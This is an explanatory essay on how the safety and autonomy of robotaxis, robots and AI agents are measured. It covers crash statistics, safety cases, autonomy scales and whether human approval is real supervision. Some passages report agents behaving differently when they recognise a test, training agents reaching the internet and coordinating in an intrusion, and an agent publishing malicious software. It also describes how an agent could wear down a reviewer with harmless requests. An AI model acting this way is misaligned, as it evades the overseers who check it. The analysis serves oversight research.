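If a robot makes n crossings without a collision, the 95% upper bound on its collision rate is about 3/n. The bound is the rate p at which (1 − p)^n = 0.05, and the 3 appears because ln 0.05 is about −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p. For 1,000 crossings the bound is 0.3%, so the record cannot rule out a robot that hits somebody once in every 333 crossings. At that rate, a company's robots making 10,000 crossings a day would hit 30 people a day.

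### The miles needed to show that a car is safe

Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study for the RAND Corporation. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Setting 3/n equal to that rate gives about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

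The table shows the miles needed for three increasingly demanding tests. The rates for human drivers are 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles.

| What the test has to show | Deaths | Injuries | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than the human rate, if none occur | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The car's own rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
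| The rate is below the human rate, if it is really 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The first row is optimistic because it assumes no failures. A single death would raise the requirement from 275 million to about 435 million miles. Even a car that kills people 80% less often than human drivers do has only about a 55% chance of passing the test by driving 275 million miles without a death.

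Most comparisons therefore use injuries and crashes, which happen often enough to measure. They are a reasonable guide to deaths only if the car is as good at avoiding severe crashes as minor ones.

### Robotaxis and human drivers

By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes with any injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer with a serious injury or death. The human rates come from police records and mileage data for the counties where Waymo operates. Waymo excludes freeways and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most.

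The percentages correspond to about 183 injury crashes, compared with about 1,024 expected from human drivers, and about three serious ones, compared with 58. If random variation in Waymo's own crash counts were the only source of error, the 95% intervals would be roughly 79% to 85% for all injuries and 85% to 99% for serious ones.

These are Waymo's figures, although the crash reports behind them are public and its methods have passed peer review. The latest peer-reviewed paper Waymo lists covers 56.7 million miles and found a 92% reduction in injury crashes for pedestrians and an 82% reduction for cyclists.

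The newest independent comparison comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, and has not yet passed peer review. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) started with the crash reports that operators must send to NHTSA, which include scrapes that no human driver would report to the police. The researchers read each description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the incident. Of the 736 crashes they kept, which involved several companies' cars, only 22% definitely or possibly met that standard.

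The count for Waymo's driverless cars was 64 crashes in about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, human drivers covered about 222 billion miles in the same places and period. Waymo's rate was 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% lower than the human rate of 4.06. The 95% interval for that reduction is about 60% to 76%, accounting only for chance variation in the 64 crashes.

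Both comparisons favour Waymo by a wide margin, but critics can question several choices:

- **Unreported crashes.** Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Without this adjustment, its 82% reduction would be about 74%.
- **Empty cars.** A robotaxi without passengers has nobody inside to injure. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, a preprint covering all operators, compared crashes above a severity threshold. Someone was injured in 28% of those involving driverless cars and 66% of those involving human-driven ones. The figure for occupied driverless cars was 44%, so empty cars explain about 42% of the gap. Waymo answers that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and crashes with an airbag deployment were also 82% rarer.
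- **The average driver.** The human rate includes drunk drivers and old cars. Waymo says that nobody has the mileage data to calculate a rate for sober drivers. An insurance study described in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) does address the age of the cars. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 90% fewer bodily-injury claims than recent human-driven models, nearly the same as its 92% reduction against all cars.
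- **Operators' descriptions.** The companies write the crash reports themselves. Jang had a language model read them, and it identified only 7 of the 26 crashes in which data on the point of contact indicated that the driverless car had struck the other vehicle. Human readers may do better, but Teoh and colleagues relied on the same descriptions.

None of these objections accounts for the whole difference. The types of crashes also suggest that driverless cars drive better than people. Jang found that in the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit another vehicle 0.12 times as often as another vehicle hit them (95% interval 0.05 to 0.23). For human drivers the ratio is 1. Abrupt braking could lower the ratio by causing other vehicles to hit the driverless cars, but Teoh and colleagues found that other vehicles rear-ended Waymo's cars 40% less often per mile than they rear-ended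 human-driven cars.

Crash rates also leave out dangerous behaviour that does not end in a crash. Waymo's 2025 school-bus fault caused no reported collisions, so it would not appear in these figures. The comparisons also exclude freeways, where California banned Waymo's cars in November 2026.

### New cities and software updates

The 3/n rule assumes that p is the same in every trial. But p may differ in a new city, where the streets and the people on them are different, and the record there is short at first. Collision Repair Mag reports that the IIHS researchers found a crash rate 4% higher than the human rate in Austin, where Waymo had driven only about 555,000 miles. About two crashes would be expected over that distance at the average human rate across the four cities studied, so one crash more or less would change the result by over 40 percentage points.

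A small sample can also make a system look safer than the evidence supports. Waymo reports 100% fewer serious-injury crashes in the Atlanta area, where its cars have had none in 8.6 million miles. The 95% upper bound on its crash rate is 3/8.6, or about 0.35 per million miles, which is higher than the human rate of 0.22. Human drivers would have about a 15% chance of having no such crashes over the same distance. Waymo's large reduction in all injury crashes there is much stronger evidence.

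A software update changes the driver, but Waymo's published rates combine all its releases because dividing the miles among them would leave too few for each. Suppose one release drives 10 million miles without a death before another replaces it. Those miles alone give an upper bound of 30 deaths per 100 million miles, about 28 times the human rate in the RAND study. Miles from earlier releases are still relevant, since most of the software is usually unchanged, but the developer can't tell from the mileage how much they should count. If the developer counts each of 200 million earlier miles as a tenth of a mile, the bound falls to 10 deaths per 100 million miles.

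Counting miles driven with an earlier software version in full would overstate the evidence that a new version is safe. For example, Waymo's August 2025 release introduced a fault involving school buses, which no number of miles with the previous version could have revealed.

### Scenario tests, track tests and simulation

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers cannot prove safety through test driving alone, and suggested adding scenario tests and simulation. In a scenario test, testers create the hazard deliberately. Suppose a child runs out in front of a car once every 100,000 miles. The car would have to drive 100 million miles to encounter this 1,000 times, but testers can stage or simulate 1,000 encounters. If the car hits nobody, the upper bound on its collision rate is 0.3% per encounter, or one such collision every 33 million miles.

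Testers can combine scenarios to estimate the total rate of harm:

harm per mile = Σ fᵢ pᵢ

Here fᵢ is how often scenario i occurs per mile, and pᵢ is the chance that the car causes harm in it. The tests estimate pᵢ, but fᵢ has to come from data on real roads. Any scenario that nobody thought of is missing from the sum, so the estimate is too low by an unknown amount.

On a test track, a self-driving car uses its real brakes, tyres and sensors, and a dummy on a moving platform can stand in for a child. Track tests can reveal that wet brakes respond late or that low sun blinds a camera, but they are slow, and a track cannot reproduce a busy street. If the developer knows the exact tests beforehand, it can tune the car to pass them.

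A simulator can test far more combinations of conditions than staged tests can. Ten values for each of five conditions, such as the child's speed and the time of day, give 100,000 combinations. A simulator can also recreate crashes too dangerous to stage. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and put its software in place of each human driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the driver who had to respond. These simulations cover mistakes that people make, but they cannot reveal mistakes that only the software would make, such as when a Cruise car pulled over with a woman under it.

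Testers check a simulator by recreating track or road runs in it and comparing the results. They should use runs that the engineers did not use to tune the simulator, and compare the details as well as the outcome. In a test of whether a car brakes for a child, they would compare when the software detected the child, how hard the car braked and where it stopped.

The size of a simulator's error determines which of its results are usable. If simulated and real stopping points differ by up to half a metre, a simulated car that stops 0.3 metres from a child has not clearly passed the test, but one that stops 2 metres away probably has.

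Testers also need to know whether the car fails in the same cases in simulation as on the road. If the simulator reproduces 80% of real failures, 1,000 clean simulated runs put an upper bound of about 0.38% (0.3%/0.8) on the real failure rate. But if the simulator does not model glare, it will miss every failure that glare causes, however many runs it completes. A good match on dry roads is also weak evidence of a good match on flooded ones. Simulated results can be misleading even for tabletop tasks. The robot-arm policies that Jin and colleagues tested did far worse on the real hammer task than on the simulated one.

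### Safety cases

No single test is sufficient, so developers need a way to combine several kinds of evidence. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases, and UN rules on automated driving require them. The table gives a short example for a sidewalk delivery robot.

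| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | In one residential district, by day, the robot injures someone in fewer than one in 100,000 deliveries. |
| Argument | To cause an injury, a person must step into the robot's path, the robot must fail to stop, and the impact must be hard enough to hurt. Each is uncommon, and together they are rare enough. |
| Evidence | Someone stepped into the robot's path about once in 50 supervised deliveries. The robot stopped in all 3,000 track tests with dummies. Impact tests indicate that at most one collision in ten at its top speed would injure a person. |
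| Assumptions | The dummies represent the people in the district, the brakes stay in good condition, and the software does not change. |

The 3,000 tests without a failure give an upper bound of one failure to stop in 1,000. The estimated injury rate is therefore at most 1/50 × 1/1,000 × 1/10, or one in 500,000 deliveries, which supports the claim with a fivefold margin.

Writing out the argument makes it easier to see when it no longer applies. If the company sends the robot to a busy shopping street where someone steps into its path on one delivery in five, the estimate rises to one in 50,000 and the claim fails. If none of the dummies used a wheelchair, the track tests provide no evidence about how well the robot stops for someone who does. A reviewer should look for such gaps, because the developer who writes the case benefits if it is accepted.

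Waymo uses a safety case to decide whether a release is safe enough, and later checks that judgement against its crash statistics. Those statistics can support the safety case as a whole without confirming each of its assumptions. Before the flood recall, for example, Waymo's overall crash rate was low even though its software would drive into deep water.

### Safety benchmarks for household robots and software agents

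Most household robots and software agents have no equivalent of crash reports and public mileage, so developers rely more on benchmarks. SafeAgentBench, which Yin and colleagues introduced in 2024, has 750 tasks in a simulated home. A safe agent should do the harmless tasks and refuse the hazardous ones. The most cautious of the agents first tested refused only 10% of the hazardous tasks that had detailed instructions. Those agents used older models, so the figure is a poor guide to current robots.

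Refusing dangerous requests is also only part of safety, because a robot can break safety rules while completing a task, as the RoboCasa tests showed. Feng and colleagues recommend interactive tests in which the robot's actions affect what happens next. They also propose introducing faults and measuring how often and how quickly the robot recovers by itself. A robot that freezes for ten seconds after a camera fails might be safe in an empty kitchen but not while holding a boiling kettle.

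OS-Harm (2025), by Kuntz and colleagues, tests software agents on 150 tasks on a virtual desktop computer. The tasks cover harmful requests from users, planted instructions, and ordinary work in which the agent might do damage by mistake. The models tested often carried out the harmful requests and occasionally took unsafe actions without being asked.

A language model scores each OS-Harm run, which makes rare failures hard to measure. Suppose such a judge detects 80% of unsafe runs but marks 5% of safe ones as unsafe. An agent that is unsafe in 1% of runs would be measured as unsafe in about 5.8%, mostly because of false alarms. People would have to check the flagged runs to find the real failures, and some of the others to estimate how many the judge missed.

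Even a perfect score is limited evidence. With safeguards on, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 resisted all ten attacks in each of 129 browser scenarios. If all 1,290 attempts were independent, the upper bound on the attack success rate would be 0.23%. But attempts in the same scenario tend to succeed or fail together, so counting scenarios is safer. This gives an upper bound of 3/129, or 2.3% of scenarios, which applies only to scenarios and attackers like those in the test.

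Ability benchmarks do not measure whether an agent stays within its authorised scope while it works. METR's time horizons, for instance, measure how long a task an agent can complete.

### Agents that recognise a test

A car would not normally behave differently just because it is being tested, although its developer may have tuned it for the test track. A language model may behave differently in a test because it can infer from details such as an invented company name or an unusually convenient password that its task is artificial. In 2025, Needham and colleagues measured how well models distinguish tests from ordinary use. Given one transcript of each kind, Gemini 2.5 Pro would correctly pick out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people.

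An agent's recognition that it is being tested matters if it changes what the agent does. In 2025 experiments, Apollo Research and OpenAI found causal evidence that this recognition made models take fewer covert actions.

Let r be the share of test runs in which the agent recognises the test, and m its rate of misbehaviour when it does not. If it never misbehaves once it recognises a test, then:

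measured rate = (1 − r)m

If the agent recognises 90% of test runs as tests (r = 0.9), a measured rate of 0.1% means that m, the rate when it believes the task is real, is 1%. Clean runs also give less evidence. Three thousand would normally give an upper bound of 0.1%, but only about 300 of them test how the agent behaves when it believes the task is real, so the bound is 1%. If r = 1, the test gives no evidence about that behaviour. Testers do not know r exactly, since a model can recognise a test without mentioning it in its written reasoning.

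Agents can also mistake a real system for a test, as Claude Mythos 5 did when it published malicious software on the internet. So besides making tests more realistic, developers need to train agents to avoid serious harm when unsure whether a system is real. Developers also need to check how agents behave in ordinary use, where the tasks are genuine.

### Safety cases during training

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that developers of the most advanced AI models should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. Safety during development matters because an agent can do harm before its release. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) applies its risk assessments to models the company has deployed externally and to some internal models that might circumvent oversight. That same month, agents in OpenAI's training runs reached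 the internet through a package server.

In September 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring a safety case before a frontier training run may continue. Such a rule would deal with risks that a review before release comes too late to prevent. The main difficulty is that the case has to cover a model that does not exist yet. Tests on the current version are evidence about the next one only if further training does not greatly change its abilities or behaviour, but the training is meant to change them. A developer could divide the run into stages and update the case after each, but the stages would have to be short enough that a dangerous ability is unlikely to appear between reviews.

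To show from behaviour alone, with 95% confidence, that an agent tries to break out in fewer than one run in 100,000, a developer would need about 300,000 independent runs without an attempt. The agent would also have to behave in those runs as it would outside a test. A developer can rely less on good behaviour if the agent has few ways to do harm. Engineers can test whether a training machine has any route to the internet without predicting the model's behaviour, though they still have to look for indirect routes, such as OpenAI's package server.

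## How autonomy can be defined and measured

A safety case has to state how much an agent will do without a person, because testing a robot with a supervisor beside it gives only weak evidence of how it will behave alone. Engineers and regulators call this autonomy, but they define it in different ways, and an agent that ranks high on one scale can rank low on another. The choice of definition may also matter in court. *An Autonomy-Based Classification*, from the European think tank interface, raises the question of who is liable if an agent causes harm.

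Graded scales of autonomy are older than today's agents. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) traces them to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea machines remotely.

### Who drives and who takes over

The best-known scale is in J3016, a standard first published in 2014 by the engineering standards body SAE International. The scale grades a driving feature by who drives and who takes over when the feature cannot continue.

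| Level | Who drives | Who takes over |
|---|---|---|
| 0, no automation | The person, perhaps with warnings or emergency braking | The person |
| 1, driver assistance | The person, while the car either steers or controls its speed | The person |
| 2, partial automation | The car steers and controls its speed, and the person watches the road | The person |
| 3, conditional automation | The car, within its operational design domain | The person, when the car asks |
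| 4, high automation | The car, within its operational design domain | The car |
| 5, full automation | The car, wherever a person could drive | The car |

The person's job changes most between levels 2 and 3. At level 2 the driver has to watch the road even while the car is steering. At level 3 the driver may look away but must respond when the car signals them to take over. At 65 miles an hour, the car travels about 290 metres in the ten seconds a driver might need to respond. At level 4 the car must stop safely by itself if nobody responds.

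The levels describe how driving duties are divided between the person and the car, not how capable or safe the car is. A shuttle that circles one car park at walking pace can be level 4, while a car that steers itself along motorways across a continent is level 2 if its driver has to supervise it. The level also depends on how the manufacturer designed the feature. If the driver of a level 2 car falls asleep, the car is still level 2, even though nobody is supervising it.

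A car's SAE level does not show whether it relies on remote assistance, in which a person gives the car information or advice but does not drive it. SAE distinguishes this from remote driving. Waymo's cars therefore count as level 4 even though remote staff help them. The car in Austin that drove past a school bus after a remote assistant's wrong answer was at level 4 throughout. SAE discourages calling driving systems "autonomous" partly because the word obscures whether a vehicle depends on outside help.

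### The person's role

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines a software agent's autonomy as the extent to which its developers design it to operate without its user's involvement. The paper illustrates five levels with one agent, keeping its model, tools, computer and request the same. The request is for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

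| User's role | What the agent does | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Suggests searches and summarises pages while the user plans the work | Directs everything |
| Collaborator | Drafts a plan and does part of the work | Edits anything and takes over at any time |
| Consultant | Plans and does the work, and asks for preferences and expertise | Pauses the agent and requests changes |
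| Approver | Chooses sources and data, and asks only for things like a password or a final confirmation | Approves, refuses or removes an obstacle |
| Observer | Writes the whole report and works around obstacles | Reads the log and can switch the agent off |

Since only the user's role varies, a highly capable agent can have little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action. An agent can also have a lot of autonomy but very little power to affect anything. Feng and colleagues give the example of an agent whose only tool is a calculator, which processes thousands of sums in the background with nobody watching.

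They define the user as whoever makes the initial request, which can be another AI agent. If a chatbot calls on a specialised medical agent, the chatbot is the medical agent's user. An agent at the approver level might therefore get all its approvals from software, so a rule that requires an approver would have to specify a human one.

### Autonomy certificates

Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body, such as a government institute or a non-profit evaluator, should certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. The developer would submit a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", which resembles a safety case but argues that the agent stays at or below a certain level. The outside body would run its own private tests, then issue the certificate or ask for changes. A certificate would cover one set of specifications in one environment. If the developer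 added a tool that can alter a database, for example, it would have to renew the certificate, though a minor change could get a faster review.

One proposed way to measure an agent's level of autonomy is an assisted evaluation. The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it misses the pass mark, a standby user helps, at first only by approving or refusing actions, then by giving advice, and then with increasing involvement until the agent passes. The least help it needs to pass determines its level.

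This procedure partly measures capability, which the definition was meant to exclude. Suppose an agent completes 70% of the tasks alone, 74% with approvals and 83% with advice. Its user would be classed as a consultant if the pass mark were 80%, but as an observer if it were 70%, even though the agent is the same. Harder tasks would also lower the agent's level. A certifier would do better to check directly whether the agent stops where its design requires it to.

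Even an accurate certificate could be a poor guide to risk. Feng and colleagues compare an agent that can earn money entirely by itself with one that needs a single approval to do so. Some developers' safety frameworks would treat only the first as having crossed a threshold, but the two are about equally risky if the user simply clicks "approve".

### What an agent can do and what it may decide

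Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) separates two things that people often combine under the word "autonomy". In IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), an agent's action space depends on its tools and its permissions to use them. Autonomy is the degree to which it can decide how to pursue a goal, which depends on its instructions and on how closely people are involved. The framework gives four versions of a software engineering agent:

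| | Smaller action space | Larger action space |
|---|---|---|
| **Less autonomy** | Lists files but needs approval to read one | Browses the web and changes files, but only with approval at each step or by a fixed procedure |
| **More autonomy** | Searches and reads any file, but cannot change files or reach outside systems | Browses the web, writes code, tests it and releases it independently |

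Distinguishing an agent's permissions from its freedom to decide how to use them is useful because they call for different controls. A company worried that an agent will delete files can remove its permission to delete, which works even if the agent misjudges the situation and no one is supervising it. If the agent has to delete some files, the company has to limit its freedom to decide which ones.

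One agent can also have different amounts of freedom for different actions, which a single level for the whole agent would hide. The framework describes an IT support agent at Dayos, a software company. The agent handles password resets without an engineer. When a connection between systems fails, it proposes a repair that an engineer must approve. It may not touch security settings.

But the autonomy half still combines how much an agent decides for itself with how closely people supervise it. One agent may follow a rigid procedure all night with nobody watching, while another may invent its own plan but ask for approval at every step. Both fall in the cell for a large action space and little autonomy, yet they fail differently. The first repeats any error in its procedure until morning, while the second relies on the person approving its steps to catch unsafe ones.

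### A limit on unsupervised steps

Osogami would measure autonomy by how many actions an agent takes before a person intervenes. If experience showed that every sequence of T − 1 autonomous actions carries a very low risk of catastrophe, regulators would accept sequences of T actions as low-risk, because one more action should add little risk. Once there was enough evidence that T actions were also very safe, the limit could rise to T + 1. He bases this on limits to the computing power used to train a model, where a safe record at one scale supports allowing a somewhat larger one.

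A developer would file three things with a regulator. For an agent that pays a company's invoices, they might be:

- **the action space:** reading invoices, comparing them with orders and paying known suppliers
- **the autonomy limit:** 20 actions before a person must step in, with an explanation of what counts as an action
- **the safety evidence:** test results and operating records for runs of up to 19 actions.

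The agent could count its own actions and shut down at the limit, and the law would penalise developers who evaded the rule.

When several agents work together, Osogami would count their actions jointly. If one agent downloads invoices and passes them to two others that check and pay them, their actions form a branching graph, and the limit applies to the graph's total size. A central controller can keep this count. Without one, the agents would have to report their actions to one another. Osogami has no solution for agents that collaborate by chance.

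Length does seem to matter. Before the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI's agents were more likely to join the message board when they could work for longer. But length is a poor measure of danger, as Osogami partly concedes. An agent can read 10,000 public web pages without harming anybody, but it can leak a payroll file with one email. He would exclude actions that are dangerous in themselves, but some harm appears only at the end of a series of otherwise harmless actions. For example, if a company keeps ten copies of a file and an agent can delete one copy per action, every run of nine deletions leaves a copy. The agent's record is therefore clean, and the rule then permits a tenth deletion, which removes the last copy.

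No one can test every sequence either. With 20 possible actions, there are about 10 trillion different sequences of ten. Regulators would have to test a sample, and the rare sequences it misses might be the dangerous ones.

Developers could also change what counts as a step. A coding agent can delete a thousand files with a thousand commands, or with one command that runs a short program it has written. Osogami leaves the definition to developers and suggests counting only actions with tangible effects, such as calls to outside services. This avoids counting every word the agent writes to itself, but it gives developers a reason to prefer large steps. A regulator would have to count the deletions inside the program as well.

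Work can also be split between agents. If each agent had been limited to 100 actions, the roughly 1,200 agents in the Hugging Face episode could still have taken about 120,000 in total. A limit on their combined actions would have prevented this only if OpenAI had known that the agents were communicating.

Osogami presents the limit as a baseline for further research and intends it to slow the growth of agents' independence. It seems most useful alongside limits on the action space. Staying within the limit does not mean a run is safe, but the limit can stop an agent that has gone wrong before it takes thousands more actions.

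### Three agents compared

The four definitions can be applied to three agents. The first is a robotaxi like Waymo's, with remote assistance. The second is an imaginary household humanoid that does routine chores alone, asks its owner before using the stove and lets a remote operator move its arms when it gets stuck. The third is a coding agent with automatic approval, where software rather than the user checks each action. SAE's levels apply only to driving, so the SAE entries for the humanoid and the coding agent are analogies.

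| Definition | Robotaxi | Household humanoid | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes over | Level 4: the car brings itself to a stop | Like level 4 with empty hands, like level 3 while holding a boiling pan | Like level 4: it can usually stop and wait safely |
| The person's role | Passenger: close to observer. Remote assistant: close to approver | Owner: approver. Remote operator: collaborator | Mostly approver, and consultant when the agent asks for a preference |
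| Action space and freedom to decide | Small space, much freedom | Large space, moderate freedom | Very large space, much freedom |
| Unsupervised steps | Many rides, or a very large number of steering and braking commands | One chore, or thousands of movements | Many tool calls, each of which may run a whole program |

The robotaxi is at or near the top by the first two definitions, but it has the smallest action space. It can drive, stop and open its doors, whereas the coding agent can issue any command its account allows. Who takes over is critical for a car on a freeway but much less important for software that can pause. Even so, an agent that stops halfway through moving a database may leave it unusable.

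The person's role depends on which person the assessor chooses. A passenger who can only name a destination and ask the car to pull over has almost no part in the driving. A remote assistant who responds to queries from the car has much more influence, but did not make the initial request, so is not a user as Feng and colleagues define the term.

An agent's step count depends on what counts as a step. Waymo's remote staff help about once every 25 rides on average. If a ride lasts 15 minutes and the car chooses ten movements a second, it makes 225,000 choices between requests for help. The same interval is only 25 steps if each ride counts as one. A limit in either unit would also have to let the car reach a safe place to stop instead of shutting down in a freeway lane.

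Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) give each agent an "agentic profile" rather than a single rank, according to the summary in Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). The profile covers autonomy, efficacy (roughly, how much the agent can change its surroundings), goal complexity and generality. The robotaxi would be high in autonomy and physical efficacy but low in generality, because it does one kind of task. The coding agent would score higher on generality and goal complexity, and its effects would mostly be on computer systems.

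A profile shows these differences, but a regulator still has to decide which profiles need strict rules. To do this, Liu and colleagues score an agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, including its autonomy, the reversibility of its actions and its access to sensitive data. A single score of 3 puts the agent in the highest risk tier, so that low scores on other dimensions cannot offset a serious danger. An agent that needs approval for every action would still be in the top tier if its actions were irreversible. All three agents in the comparison can do irreversible harm, so they would probably all be in the top tier, and the tiers would not help a regulator distinguish between them.

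### Capability and the autonomy people grant

None of these definitions measures how good an agent is at its work. METR's time horizons do. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, gives the same tasks to an agent and fits a curve to the results. In simplified form:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, and b sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon h is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. Anthropic cites METR's estimate of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR estimated 16 hours or more for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, but considers values above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

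An agent with a five-hour horizon fails half of the tasks that take a person five hours, so the horizon does not show that a user can safely leave the agent alone for that long. With b = 1, the agent would succeed on 80% of tasks that take a person 75 minutes and reach 99% only on tasks of about three minutes. The horizon also measures a task's difficulty by the time a person needs, and the agent may need much less or more.

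Anthropic measured what people let its agents do in practice. For Claude Code, its coding agent, it timed each turn, from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, grew from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. The growth was smooth across model releases, which suggests that it came from users' habits and the product as well as the models' abilities.

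Anthropic concludes from this that its models can handle more autonomy than people give them. The comparison with METR is weak support, as Anthropic partly acknowledges, because a 42-minute turn may contain work that would take a person a whole day. Anthropic's data on its own staff are more relevant. From August to December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. But the models also improved in those months, so the figures do not show that the earlier models could have managed with less supervision.

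Turn length is an imperfect measure of autonomy. Anthropic sells a mode that makes one model produce text 2.5 times faster, which could cut a 45-minute turn to as little as 18 minutes without any change in supervision. The longest turns also became somewhat shorter after mid-January, when the number of users was doubling and many were new.

People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions, they did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving each action to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but users interrupted for mixed reasons. In 32% of cases they supplied missing context or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow or doing too much. Preventing a dangerous action is not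 among the common reasons Anthropic lists.

The agent also limits its own autonomy by stopping to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, it asked more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. Its most common reason for stopping, in 35% of cases, was to offer a choice between approaches.

Anthropic also examined 998,481 tool calls by agents that its customers had built. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls, and 0.8%, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible. Claude classified the calls and sometimes identified human involvement where there was none, so the 73% is an upper limit. People were involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex, where mistakes are probably hardest to spot.

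Much of this describes Claude Code, which has since changed. It originally asked for approval before every file change and command. In March 2026, Anthropic introduced a mode in which software makes these approval decisions (*Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026), and it became available to all users in July. On 14 August, Anthropic made it the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). On 22 October, the company announced that most of its other Claude apps would follow a week later.

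In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier checks each tool call and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. After three blocked calls in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. Changing the default gave agents more autonomy without making any model more capable. Certificates based on a developer's design are therefore weak evidence of autonomy, because the developer can quickly change the default and users can easily override it. Anthropic argues that the model, the user and the product together determine how much autonomy an agent exercises, so tests before release cannot fully establish it.

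### Whether approval is real supervision

Under all four definitions, an agent is less autonomous if a person has to take over, approve or step in. None of the definitions covers how well the person does this. IMDA warns of automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system too much, especially when it has been reliable in the past.

Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. This rate alone does not prove that users are careless, since most commands are safe. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 requests are dangerous. A user who approves 970 of the 1,000 might be careful, refusing all 10 dangerous requests and 20 others for reasons of taste, or careless, refusing only one dangerous request and 29 harmless ones.

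To measure attention directly, Anthropic had a research company hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through the session, the study replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

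The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that the testers had approved. Of the 116 commands it missed, the testers stopped only 6, about one in twenty. By these figures, a tired reviewer adds little. Using both checks would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6% instead of 89.0%.

The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing at stake, so developers protecting their own code might look more carefully. Anthropic also ran the study to justify a change to its own product, and no one independent has repeated it. Still, even testers three times as attentive would have missed more than half of the commands.

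Evidence from real use is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. But users chose the mode, those who choose manual approval may be doing riskier work, and an AI model did the grading. Apollo Research also tested the classifier with artificial attacks, and it still missed 7% of them after Anthropic had strengthened it.

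Feng and colleagues warn that a misaligned agent could take advantage of a disengaged user to get risky actions approved. If the user's attention falls with every request in a session, the agent could do this by making many harmless requests before the harmful one. Inattention can also undermine Osogami's limit, because if a tired user clicks "continue" every 20 actions, the agent can work all day without technically exceeding it.

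Approval may work better when requests are rare and worth reading. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents and 3% of individual requests, although many of the plan rejections probably reflect preference rather than danger. Anthropic still recommends that users review the actions themselves for important changes to live systems. That advice fits its experiment only if such reviews are rare enough for people to stay alert.

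Anthropic argues that regulators should not require a person to approve every action and should ask instead whether people can monitor an agent and intervene effectively. The company benefits commercially from such a policy, but its evidence does support not requiring approval for every action. Regulators would still need a way to measure whether oversight is effective. IMDA suggests tracking how often reviewers reject or modify an agent's actions and how quickly they respond, since very few rejections or very fast answers may indicate rubber-stamping. But the rejection rate can mislead, as the example of the careful and careless users shows. A company can learn more by occasionally replacing a harmless request with a dangerous-looking one that cannot run, and counting how many its reviewers refuse. If 1,000 real requests include 10 dangerous ones and reviewers catch 13.6% of them, between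 eight and nine will go ahead, compared with 10 if nobody reviews anything.

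## How the law treats vehicles and robots

Governments check new vehicles in two main ways. Under type approval, which Europe and Japan use, an authority examines a model before the manufacturer may sell it. Under self-certification, which the United States uses, the manufacturer declares that the model meets the legal standards, and the government investigates later if something seems wrong. Both systems developed around human drivers, who had to pass a separate test, whereas the manufacturer of a driverless car also supplies the system that drives it.

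### The two UN instruments

On 24 June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted rules that suit both systems. According to *The UN GTR for ADS*, by the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT, Global Technical Regulation No. 26 contains requirements for countries to write into their own law, whichever system they use. UN Regulation No. 185 applies the same technical requirements to type approval, and countries that apply the regulation recognise one another's approvals.

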